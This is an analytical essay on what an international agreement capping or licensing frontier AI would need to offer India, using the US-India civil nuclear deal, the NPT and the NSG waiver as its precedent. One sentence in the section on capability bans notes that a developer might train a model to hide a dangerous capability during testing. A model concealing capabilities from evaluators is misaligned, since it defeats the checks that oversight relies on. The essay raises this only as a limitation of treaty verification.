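# What it would take for India to accept binding international limits on frontier AI

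## Binding limits on AI and why India's consent is in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A binding limit would be an obligation under international law that restricts how anyone trains or deploys those models. None exists as of December 2026. American companies build most frontier models and Chinese companies build most of the rest, so discussions of limits usually start with the American and Chinese governments. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that stricter regulation of frontier development would require Washington and Beijing to cooperate, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

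Two governments could start a regime of binding limits on frontier AI, but keeping it going for decades would take more of them, and it is hard to predict whether India, a large country, would join. Since 1968 India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because the treaty gives five states privileges it denies to all others. Yet between 2005 and 2008 India agreed to let international inspectors into its civilian nuclear plants in return for recognition, access to fuel and technology, and an exception for India alone. What would an AI agreement have to offer India to get a similar result?

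### What a binding limit could consist of

The simplest instrument is a compute cap, a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Engineers estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, by the number of text fragments (tokens) in its training data, and then by six. The factor of six is used because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training program corrects it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ but fall just under one of 10²⁶.

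Developers and regulators can both calculate the number of operations before training starts, which is most of the cap's appeal. Its weakness is that developers learn to get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed cap restrains them less each year and some body needs the power to lower it. Who sits on that body could matter to India as much as the initial cap.

Under a licensing system, a large training run is lawful only after an authority approves it. The developer might have to show how it protects the model from theft, or which test results would make it stop. Licensing adapts to circumstances better than a cap, but that flexibility gives the licensor discretion. If an international board issues the licences, a state without a vote on the board has to ask other states for permission. If each state licenses its own companies, other states need some way to check its licensing.

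Checking would largely mean inspecting data centres. The Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. The run in the example would occupy some 26,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw tens of megawatts. Inspectors can find a building like that, count the chips and read the electricity meter. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would need some record of what the chips are doing, and companies and armed forces both have reasons to resist providing one.

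A treaty could also ban models with specific capabilities, such as the ability to give practical help with making a pathogen or to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. This would restrict dangerous models without restricting large models that are harmless. But a test can find a capability only once a model has it, and a developer may be able to train the model to hide the capability during testing.

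All of these measures could also appear in a voluntary pledge. A state that breaks a pledge loses some goodwill. A party to a treaty must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. After a serious breach, the other parties may suspend their own obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out these rules. India never joined that convention, but its core rules bind India as customary international law. These rules do not guarantee enforcement. India's view matters because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

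### What exists in December 2026

One AI agreement does have the form of a treaty, and it comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. *1st International AI Treaty*, by Gupta, reported that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom signed it in September 2024, after 57 countries had taken part in its adoption. India was not one of the 57. The convention binds the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a remedy when AI violates their rights. It exempts national security. It has no compute cap, licensing requirement or inspectors, so a company could train a model of any size without putting its government in breach. The EU's AI Act is also binding and adds duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is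 the law of one market, which foreign companies accept when they sell there.

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment that does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting of governments and others, where India can speak like every other member state. Neither body can impose obligations on states, and neither covers military AI.

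President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is not an agreement between states. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. A licensing authority might well ask for the same things, but the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to later "laws or regulations".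 Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only a start.

The United States and China have the most direct government talks on frontier AI, but so far the talks commit them to very little. After the two leaders met in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue, but Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, both governments said they would hold an AI dialogue in November and open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

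Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what threshold would trigger an alert or what the other side would then have to do. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A channel like this may be useful in a crisis, but it does not restrict what either country trains.

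Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement has no published text and no way to check compliance, so it is best read as a political understanding. Even as a treaty, it would restrict only one use of AI and would not restrict training.

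Trump also said that he and Xi both favoured minimum guardrails, though the two had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They disagreed about wider rules, with Xi calling for the technology to stay under human control and Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that Trump opposed global rules at the Shenzhen meeting.

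The US government, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, does not currently want a binding global limit, but it does impose some limits by itself. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. According to AsiaOne, the new steps cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. American export controls can therefore apply in third countries without anyone there having agreed to them.

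### The NPT's two classes of state

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a date that had already passed when the treaty opened. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and, from October 1964, China. Under the treaty's wording, every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, including India, which tested a device in 1974 and several more in 1998.

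Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states agree not to give nuclear weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to accept inspection. Each of the five can also veto any amendment, so the other parties cannot move the cut-off date without their consent.

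In 1965 India supported a UN General Assembly resolution that called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It later objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped new states from acquiring nuclear weapons but let the existing nuclear powers expand their arsenals.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee and soon afterwards foreign minister, published "Against Nuclear Apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998, a few months after India's nuclear tests. The title's comparison to South Africa's system of racial rule turned a complaint about treaty drafting into a moral charge, and the phrase stuck. Singh objected that the NPT's members had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent by extending the treaty without an end date in 1995, while the five recognised nuclear states still treated their own weapons as essential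 to their safety. He argued that India's security therefore required either global disarmament or a principle of equal and legitimate security for all.

The charge has weak points. Nearly every developing country joined the NPT, and many presumably judged that a neighbour's promise not to arm was worth more than an option to arm that they would never use. Singh's argument also supports either abolishing the classes or putting India in the better one. In 2008 an exception for India alone largely satisfied Indian governments, which it should not have done if they objected to inequality as such.

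Sameer Patil, a senior fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, applied the objection to AI in a December 2023 newspaper essay, *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open*. India had just hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, whose final declaration promised to include the needs of the Global South in AI development. Patil read this emphasis as an attempt to avoid "AI Colonialism", and as a lesson India had learned from the NPT and "nuclear apartheid". The essay overstates the Global South's exclusion from the NPT regime, since most of the Global South belongs to it, though on lesser terms. It is also one analyst's interpretation and does not commit the government. But it shows that the language of the nuclear dispute was already being applied to AI before anyone had asked India to accept a limit on AI.

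An AI treaty could divide states by date, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its cutoff of 1 January 1967. Suppose it capped new training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP but let developers keep whatever they had trained before it took effect. The same cap would apply to every country, but those that already had models above it would keep them, and the rest could never build their own.

### Why India's consent matters and why it is uncertain

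India has more than 1.4 billion people, a market that AI companies are reluctant to lose. That market is also attracting data centres. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of Indian investment two months later. Nasscom, the industry association, counts more than five million workers in the country's technology sector. If a cap covered other countries but not India, developers would have a reason to move their training runs to India, where they would find data centres and engineers.

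An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of today's frontier training, so it could work without India in its first years. India's absence would matter more later, as chips spread and the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Its standing among developing countries might matter sooner. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in that series of global summits to be held in a developing country. If India called a treaty a rich countries' club, other governments would find it easier to stay out.

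The nuclear record gives mixed evidence about what India would do, and opinion inside the country offers only hints. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (October 2026) reported that industry experts thought India needed a framework suited to its own languages, scale and AI industry, but disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough. Two years earlier, a lawyer whom Gupta quoted on the European convention wanted India to lead in legislating on technology rather than fall in line with international frameworks. These people speak for industry, and they were reacting to texts that other countries had written without India, not weighing an offer that included something for India.

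No one has made India such an offer, so its answer can only be inferred. The closest precedent is the civil nuclear deal, which shows what India gave up, and what it got in return, when other states offered it a way around a rule it had rejected. But that is a single case, and it concerned a weapon India already had. India's decisions on other treaties provide more cases and can show whether it resists unequal terms consistently or only when they put it at a disadvantage.

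Official statements on AI record what the government says it wants, but they are easy to make, and diplomats write them partly as opening bids. India's spending on chips and models is better evidence of what it lacks. It therefore also helps show how much India would value a supply assurance, a promise that other states will not later cut off its access. Draft AI treaties set out the likely demands in detail, although no government has adopted one. Bargaining analysis compares the terms of a possible agreement with India's outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out. This comparison can show that an offer is too small, but only by assuming what India values, and those assumptions have to come from the other evidence.

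## What India gave and got in the civil nuclear deal

The deal set aside rules that were largely a response to India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States organised the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, and a few years later stopped its own nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2012). From 1992, NSG members would sell reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if it put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, which India could not do while keeping its weapons.

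India also had a grievance about fuel. In a 1963 agreement, the US government guaranteed fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, but it later stopped supplying them. In a speech to Parliament published by the Indian news site Rediff, Manmohan Singh, the prime minister who negotiated the civil nuclear deal, cited Tarapur to explain why India needed reliable supplies. Much of what India asked for after 2005 makes sense as protection against another fuel cutoff.

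### The joint statement of July 2005

Singh and President George W. Bush announced the deal in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. This wording avoids the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon state" but still puts India above an ordinary non-nuclear state.

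Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with other governments to change the international rules, but he could make neither change by himself. In the meantime, he would encourage other suppliers to consider supplying fuel for Tarapur and consult partners about admitting India to two international research projects, one on fusion and one on advanced reactors.

India's list was longer, but only part of it was new. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that normally gives inspectors wider access. The rest mostly continued or extended existing policy. India would maintain its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and work with the United States towards a treaty ending the production of material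 for weapons. It would not export enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce such material, to countries without it, and it would align its export controls with international guidelines. Less than eight months later, the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) listed all these continuing policies as already fulfilled.

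### Fourteen reactors out of 22

Singh laid that document, the separation plan, before Parliament on 7 March 2006. A reactor that burns uranium to make electricity also makes plutonium, and a reprocessing plant can extract it for weapons. Every reactor India kept off the civilian list could therefore still serve the weapons programme.

The plan put 14 of India's 22 thermal power reactors, built or under construction, on the civilian list, and India would offer them for safeguards in stages between 2006 and 2014. Four were already under safeguards, and the Congressional Research Service also counts the two that Russia was building at Kudankulam as safeguarded. India's new concession was therefore the other eight, which were Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each. Safeguarding all 14 would raise the share of India's thermal reactor capacity under safeguards from 19 to 65 per cent.

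Singh had given Indian lawmakers the same 65 per cent figure on 27 February, before Bush arrived in New Delhi for the final talks. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* concluded that the plan largely matched India's positions before those talks.

India kept eight reactors outside international safeguards, along with its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing plants, and the two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. The Indian government also set the test for which facilities counted as civilian. A facility qualified if the government judged it irrelevant to the weapons programme, but even a facility with no weapons role would stay off the list if it stood inside a larger military site. Reactors on the military side could keep supplying the public grid. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether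 this amounted to a real separation.

India promised to put all future civilian reactors under safeguards but kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civilian. That promise alone would not constrain India, but foreign suppliers would be able to sell only to plants under safeguards, so India would have to class any reactor that needed imported fuel as civilian.

The plan did affect the weapons programme in one way. India agreed to close CIRUS, a research reactor, in 2010, and did so on the last day of that year. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, thought the government had given away far too much. In *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), he put the reactor's output at a third of India's annual production of weapons-grade plutonium and complained that no replacement was under construction.

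### What Congress attached

Since 1978, US law had barred significant nuclear exports to any country without safeguards on all its nuclear activities, except the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. It also required the government to end exports to any other country that tested a nuclear device, as India did in 1998. The House voted 359 to 68 in July 2006 to allow an exception for India, and the Senate voted 85 to 12 in November. Bush signed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* on 18 December.

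The Hyde Act let the president waive those rules once he had determined that seven things had happened:

- India had produced a credible separation plan and declared its civilian facilities.
- India and the IAEA had completed the steps needed before signing a permanent safeguards agreement.
- They were making substantial progress on an Additional Protocol.
- India was working actively for a treaty to end production of material for weapons.
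- It was supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.
- It was securing its nuclear technology through export controls and international guidelines.
- The NSG had agreed by consensus to let its members sell to India.

Most of this repeated what India had offered in 2005. India did not control the last condition, since any NSG member could block consensus.

The act allowed the president to disregard anything India had done before 18 July 2005, including its nuclear tests, but under section 106 the waivers would lapse if India tested again. An American statute cannot forbid India to test, though it could penalize a test by ending American supply. Chellaney therefore overstated the effect of section 106 when he described it as an explicit and permanent ban on Indian testing.

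Congress also worried that fuel imports could indirectly help India build weapons. India has little uranium, and importing fuel for civilian reactors could free more of its own supply for weapons. Inspections of civilian plants could not prevent this, so the act required the president to report every year on how much uranium India mined, how much it had probably used for weapons and whether imports had affected weapons production.

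Other provisions had little to do with reactors. In one, Congress made it American policy to secure India's full participation in efforts to isolate Iran over its nuclear programme. In *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act* (2006), Bush said that approving the act did not mean adopting its statements of foreign policy. That helped Singh, who had to show Indian critics that the deal did not put the country's diplomacy under American direction.

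### The fuel promises in the 123 Agreement

Nuclear trade with the United States also needs a bilateral treaty setting its terms, known as a 123 Agreement after the section of American law that requires it. The two governments announced on 27 July 2007 that they had agreed on a text. Article 2 of the version they later signed, the US–India *Agreement for Cooperation* (2008), does not interfere with either side's unsafeguarded nuclear activities, including those at military facilities. The agreement does not mention nuclear testing.

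Article 5.6 contains the supply assurance, taken almost word for word from the separation plan. The United States undertook to help create the conditions for India to buy fuel from companies in several countries, and added four steps:

- It was willing to write fuel assurances into the bilateral agreement.
- It would join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA.
- It would support an Indian strategic reserve of fuel, to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors.
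- If supply failed anyway, it would join India in convening friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore it.

These assurances are weaker than they look. In the 123 Agreement, the United States says it is willing to include fuel assurances in that same agreement, but the negotiators never replaced that line with the assurances themselves. The other steps oblige Washington to support, seek and convene, and none of them obliges anyone to deliver a given quantity of uranium.

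The agreement runs for 40 years, but under Article 14 either government can end it on one year's notice. If consultations fail, the government that wants to leave can stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied, provided it pays fair market value. American law requires this right of return in case the buyer tests a nuclear weapon. Article 14 states the right in general terms and says the two governments will consider whether the circumstances arose from a changed security environment or from similar actions by other states. An Indian government that tested after a Chinese or Pakistani test could cite this provision, though it would not oblige the United States to keep selling.

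India's safeguards obligations would outlast the agreement, because Article 16 keeps them in force for as long as the supplied material or equipment remains in India. Article 16 also preserves the paragraph that mentions the "corrective measures" India may take if foreign fuel stops arriving, but not the paragraphs that contain the fuel assurances. However, India could cite Article 14 in arguing that the assurances survive, since it says that ending cooperation is not meant to reduce India's rights under Article 5.6.

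### The confidence vote of July 2008

The Indian executive can conclude a treaty without a vote in Parliament, but Singh's coalition, the United Progressive Alliance, had no majority without the Left Front, a group of communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal. After the July 2007 announcement, the Left Front threatened to bring the government down if it negotiated safeguards with the IAEA. Officials said repeatedly that the government would not risk an early election, and the deal stalled for some months.

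In November 2007 the Left Front let the talks begin, on the understanding that the government would bring the resulting text to a joint committee before going to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The committee last met on 25 June 2008, and the government never showed it the text. On 9 July the IAEA circulated the draft to its board at India's request, and four Left Front parties withdrew their support the same day.

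Singh's government survived the confidence vote of 22 July 2008 by 275 votes to 256, amid defections from several parties. Three years of diplomacy depended on the result, and the government would have lost if ten of its supporters had voted the other way. The main opposition, the Bharatiya Janata Party, also opposed the deal and said it would try to renegotiate the terms if it returned to power. Singh's coalition gained seats in the 2009 election, so the deal did not do it serious electoral damage. Still, any government that wants India to sign a difficult treaty has to consider that the prime minister may have only a narrow majority.

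### The safeguards agreement, clause by clause

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August 2008. India signed it on 2 February 2009, and it took effect on 11 May. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009, INFCIRC/754) covers only the facilities India lists, any foreign supplies India has agreed to put under safeguards, and the nuclear material that comes from either. India commits not to use any of these for weapons or other military purposes.

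Paragraphs 13 and 14 gave India control over the timing. It would declare its civilian facilities once it decided that conditions were right, and would then add them to an annex one at a time, "on the basis of its sole determination". The annex was an empty table at signature. Anil Kakodkar, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, said in July 2008 that India would class as civilian only facilities that benefited from full nuclear cooperation. India submitted its first 14 facilities in October 2009, with six of the planned reactors still to follow. By then it had supply arrangements with French, Russian and Kazakh companies.

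The preamble states that access to the international fuel market, including uninterrupted supply from companies in several countries, is "an essential basis" of India's consent to safeguards. So is support for a strategic fuel reserve that would protect India's reactors throughout their lifetime. The preamble also states that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies fail.

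Ending safeguards is much harder for India than accepting them. Under paragraph 32 of the safeguards agreement, safeguards on a facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Nuclear material can leave safeguards if it is returned to its supplier, used up, or replaced by India with an equivalent amount of other material. India has no right to withdraw from the agreement on notice. Under paragraph 109, the agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers or both sides agree to terminate it.

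If the board finds that India has broken the agreement, it first calls on India to remedy the breach. It can then use its powers under the IAEA's founding statute, which include reporting a country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors may not draw conclusions about a problem until India has had a chance to explain it, but India cannot block those conclusions.

India's Additional Protocol was less demanding. The usual version helps inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity, which would make little sense in a country with an acknowledged weapons programme. India's version mainly requires it to report its nuclear exports. These were better terms than Chellaney had predicted, since he expected India to have to accept the version written for non-nuclear-weapon states.

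### Does "corrective measures" give India a right?

Singh told Parliament in August 2006 that India would have a right to take corrective measures if fuel supplies failed. Chellaney answered that the agreement contains no such right. The phrase "corrective measures" appears once, undefined, in the preamble. The operative paragraphs promise no fuel and do not allow India to remove a reactor from safeguards because fuel supplies have stopped. Chellaney also pointed out that the government was relying on the agreement's preamble after dismissing the Hyde Act's opening policy sections as non-binding.

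His argument that the word "may", rather than "shall", proves India had no entitlement is poor. Treaties ordinarily use "may" to give permission and "shall" to impose a duty, so a right would normally be written with "may". The real difficulty is where the phrase appears.

The government held that safeguards and fuel formed a single bargain, and that the preamble recorded this. Kakodkar described corrective measures as "unspecified sovereign actions", which suggests the vagueness was deliberate. The operative text gives the government's reading a little support, since paragraph 4 calls India's supply arrangements essential to the agreement's objective and paragraph 10 preserves India's other rights under international law.

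India may have a further legal argument in the words "essential basis". Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses nearly the same phrase. In rare cases, it lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. India would struggle to meet that condition, since the preamble explicitly discusses the loss of foreign fuel.

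Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, told its board on 1 August 2008 that safeguards could end only as the safeguards agreement provides and that the preamble gave "contextual background". The US State Department had already said that corrective measures could not detract from safeguards on the nuclear items covered by the 123 Agreement. Chellaney is therefore probably right about a reactor that runs on imported fuel. He was less sure about the eight Indian-built reactors. Citing two legal papers, he thought India might be able to withdraw them from safeguards after removing all the foreign material, although paragraph 32 suggests it could not.

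The phrase still helped Singh politically, because he could show Parliament a written link between fuel supply and inspections, but it gave India little else. If fuel were actually cut off, India would be protected by its stockpile and by suppliers other than the United States, and it would need no special clause to use either.

### How 45 governments came to agree

The NSG had 45 members in 2008 and decided by consensus. Dawn's *NSG 'hawks' deal blow to India-US agreement* (2008) reports that up to 20 members asked for changes to the American draft at the meeting on 21 and 22 August. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as the leaders of this group. They wanted nuclear trade with India to stop if it conducted another nuclear test, and a ban on selling it certain technologies.

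The draft had become weaker since the United States first circulated it in 2006. Under the early version, a government could sell to India only if it was satisfied that India was still meeting all its commitments. By August 2008 that condition was gone, and the draft called only for members to stay in contact and consult.

The United States then put pressure on the six. Diplomats told Dawn that David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, called in the envoys of the six on 28 August and told them that Washington was shocked by the first meeting and that India felt betrayed. Gienger and Tirone, in *India, U.S. Plan Push on Atomic Agreement in Congress* (2008), described months of phone calls and arm-twisting.

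The group met again in Vienna on 4 September. On the second day Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, issued a statement restating India's positions on disarmament and its voluntary moratorium. The talks broke up at 2.30 the next morning without agreement on whether a nuclear test should end trade automatically. By then, according to the Pacific Forum, Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised text and only Austria and Ireland still objected, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Bush reportedly intervened before talks resumed. Varadarajan reported in *Thirty words that saved the day* (2008) that the dispute was over some thirty words. The group adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September.

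Several governments said afterwards that Mukherjee's statement had persuaded them. It contained no new commitment, so it probably mattered mainly as a public justification for governments that no longer wanted to be the last to object. One diplomat told Reuters that nobody clapped when the decision came, because many delegations felt the Americans had pressured them into it. Some objectors did get assurances outside the waiver, which went into the group's internal records. A diplomat told Varadarajan that these assurances were that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's record before approving any transfer.

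### What the waiver says about testing

The waiver exempts India from the rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its facilities (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008). Members may now sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in safeguarded plants, but the waiver does not oblige them to. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remain subject to the group's guidelines on restraint.

The text ties trade to testing. It notes commitments that India has taken on voluntarily, including the moratorium on testing, and adopts the new trade policy "based on" those commitments, as India restated them on 5 September. If any member thinks circumstances require consultation, the members will meet and act under paragraph 16 of their guidelines. That paragraph covers breaches of understandings between suppliers and buyers, and specifically mentions a nuclear explosion.

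The waiver does not specify what NSG members must do if India tests, and leaving this open allowed both India and the members to accept it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a collective cut-off would need consensus, so one friendly government could block it, though any member could still stop its own sales. Two days before the decision, a spokesman for Singh's Congress Party said that India was ready to test a hundred times if its national interest required it. On the day of the decision, New Zealand declared that an Indian test would make the exemption void. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, warned that India believed it had secured the means to soften the consequences of a test, while NSG members believed they could isolate India again if it broke its pledge.

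### Signature, and a promise undercut

Bush sent the 123 Agreement to Congress on 10 September. The House approved it by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October, after agreeing to skip the usual waiting period. Bush signed the approval into law on 8 October. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, and Mukherjee signed the agreement in Washington on 10 October, and it took effect on 6 December.

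The approval law is hard to reconcile with the fuel promises. Under that law, US policy is to try to stop other suppliers from replacing American nuclear exports to India if Washington cuts them off under US law. Under Article 5.6, Washington would help India convene those same suppliers to restore its fuel supply. The two are compatible if Article 5.6 covers only disruptions the United States did not cause, such as a commercial failure. But India most feared another cutoff like the one at Tarapur, which the United States had caused.

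| What India gave | What India received | What India refused to give |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors, eight of them newly offered | Permission for NSG members to sell it reactors and fuel for safeguarded plants | Safeguards on the other eight reactors and on its fast breeders |
| Safeguards on all future civilian reactors | The sole right to decide which future reactors are civilian | Any outside say in that decision |
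| Closure of the CIRUS reactor | A 123 Agreement that leaves its military programme alone | Limits on its military reactors, or an early halt to making material for weapons |
| A renewed voluntary moratorium on testing | A waiver with no automatic cut-off after a test | A legal ban on testing |
| Export controls that follow NSG guidelines | Consultation on changes to those guidelines, without a vote | Membership of the NPT |
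| A promise not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology | American fuel assurances and support for a strategic reserve | Safeguards before it judged that conditions were right |

India's commitments were firmer than its suppliers'. Once India lists a reactor, the safeguards on it are almost irrevocable, while its suppliers are free to stop selling. India could choose when to list its reactors, which reduced the risk of accepting safeguards and then losing supply at the start but doesn't protect it afterwards.

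The deal also gave India less than the full status of a nuclear-weapon state. Warburg, writing in the *Nonproliferation Review*, called the deal de facto recognition of India as a nuclear-weapon power, but American law, which uses the NPT's cut-off date, continued to class India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Singh had promised Parliament in July 2005 that India would accept the same obligations as the United States and would never accept discrimination. Yet Chellaney pointed out that the five recognised powers can withdraw their civilian facilities from inspection, while India cannot.

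India thus accepted unequal terms in its civilian programme, but it kept the decisions it considered vital to its security in its own hands.

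## What the nuclear deal delivered after 2008

India's most urgent need in 2008 was uranium, which it got quickly. Fuel was so short that the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation ran its reactors at about 50 per cent of capacity in the financial year 2008–09. Foreign suppliers began deliveries after the NSG waiver, and by 2012–13 the reactors were running at an average of about 80 per cent. Bigger contracts followed in 2015, when Kazakhstan agreed to supply 5,000 tonnes over five years and the Canadian company Cameco about 3,000 tonnes.

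India was also mining more of its own uranium in those years, so imports do not explain the whole recovery. The imports probably also left more Indian uranium for the eight reactors outside safeguards, as the US Congress had feared in 2006.

India also had to make a nuclear agreement with each government whose companies would sell to it, and it has done so with at least ten NSG supplier states, according to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024). Some of these agreements took a long time to produce results. Australia, which has the world's largest known uranium reserves, signed one with India in 2014, but the deal that gives India access to those reserves came only in 2026, according to *Can Australian uranium fuel India’s nuclear future without sparking arms race?* (Mukherji, 2026).

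### Twelve reactors that stayed on paper

The United States expected to sell reactors. India formally committed in 2008 to buying them, according to *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2023) by Ashley Tellis, who had helped negotiate the deal for the American side. Fifteen years later, India had still not bought one. The main plan was for the American company Westinghouse to supply six AP1000 reactors in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The French company EDF was to supply six more at Jaitapur, on the west coast. Hibbs found in 2024 that none of the 12 had materialised.

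Much of the trouble came from an Indian law on nuclear accidents. The usual international rule makes a plant's operator solely liable, up to a cap, so that victims know whom to claim from and suppliers face no claims. Singh's government introduced a bill on those lines. While Parliament was debating it in 2010, a court ruling revived public anger about the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. Protecting foreign suppliers became very hard to defend, and Singh could not force the bill through because his party had no majority of its own.

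Parliament instead passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which still required the operator to compensate victims first. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* lists three grounds on which the operator could then try to recover the money from a supplier: the contract allowed it, someone had caused the accident deliberately, or the supplier had contributed to the accident, for instance by delivering defective equipment or poor service. The last ground frightened companies. If a hidden flaw in an American valve caused an accident, the Indian operator could pursue the manufacturer even if their contract gave it no such right.

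Indian officials tried to reassure suppliers without amending the law. The rules they issued in 2011 and the answers to frequently asked questions they published in 2015 both described limits on what a supplier could owe. But Indian courts would interpret the law, and no ministry could promise how they would rule. A nuclear insurance pool, also from 2015, did not help much either. According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, companies disliked the cost of the cover and thought they would still face claims. Tellis suggested writing the limits into each sales contract. The Nuclear Power Corporation had resisted this because the limits were already in the law, and Tellis thought its refusal only made suppliers more suspicious.

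Russia kept building reactors under the same law. The fifth Russian-designed reactor at Kudankulam received its pressure vessel in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactor pressure vessel installed at Indian nuclear plant* (2026). Tellis argues that Russia could continue because its supplier, Rosatom, belongs to a state that can absorb the risk of a lawsuit. State ownership cannot be the full explanation, because EDF is also state-owned and has not closed its deal.

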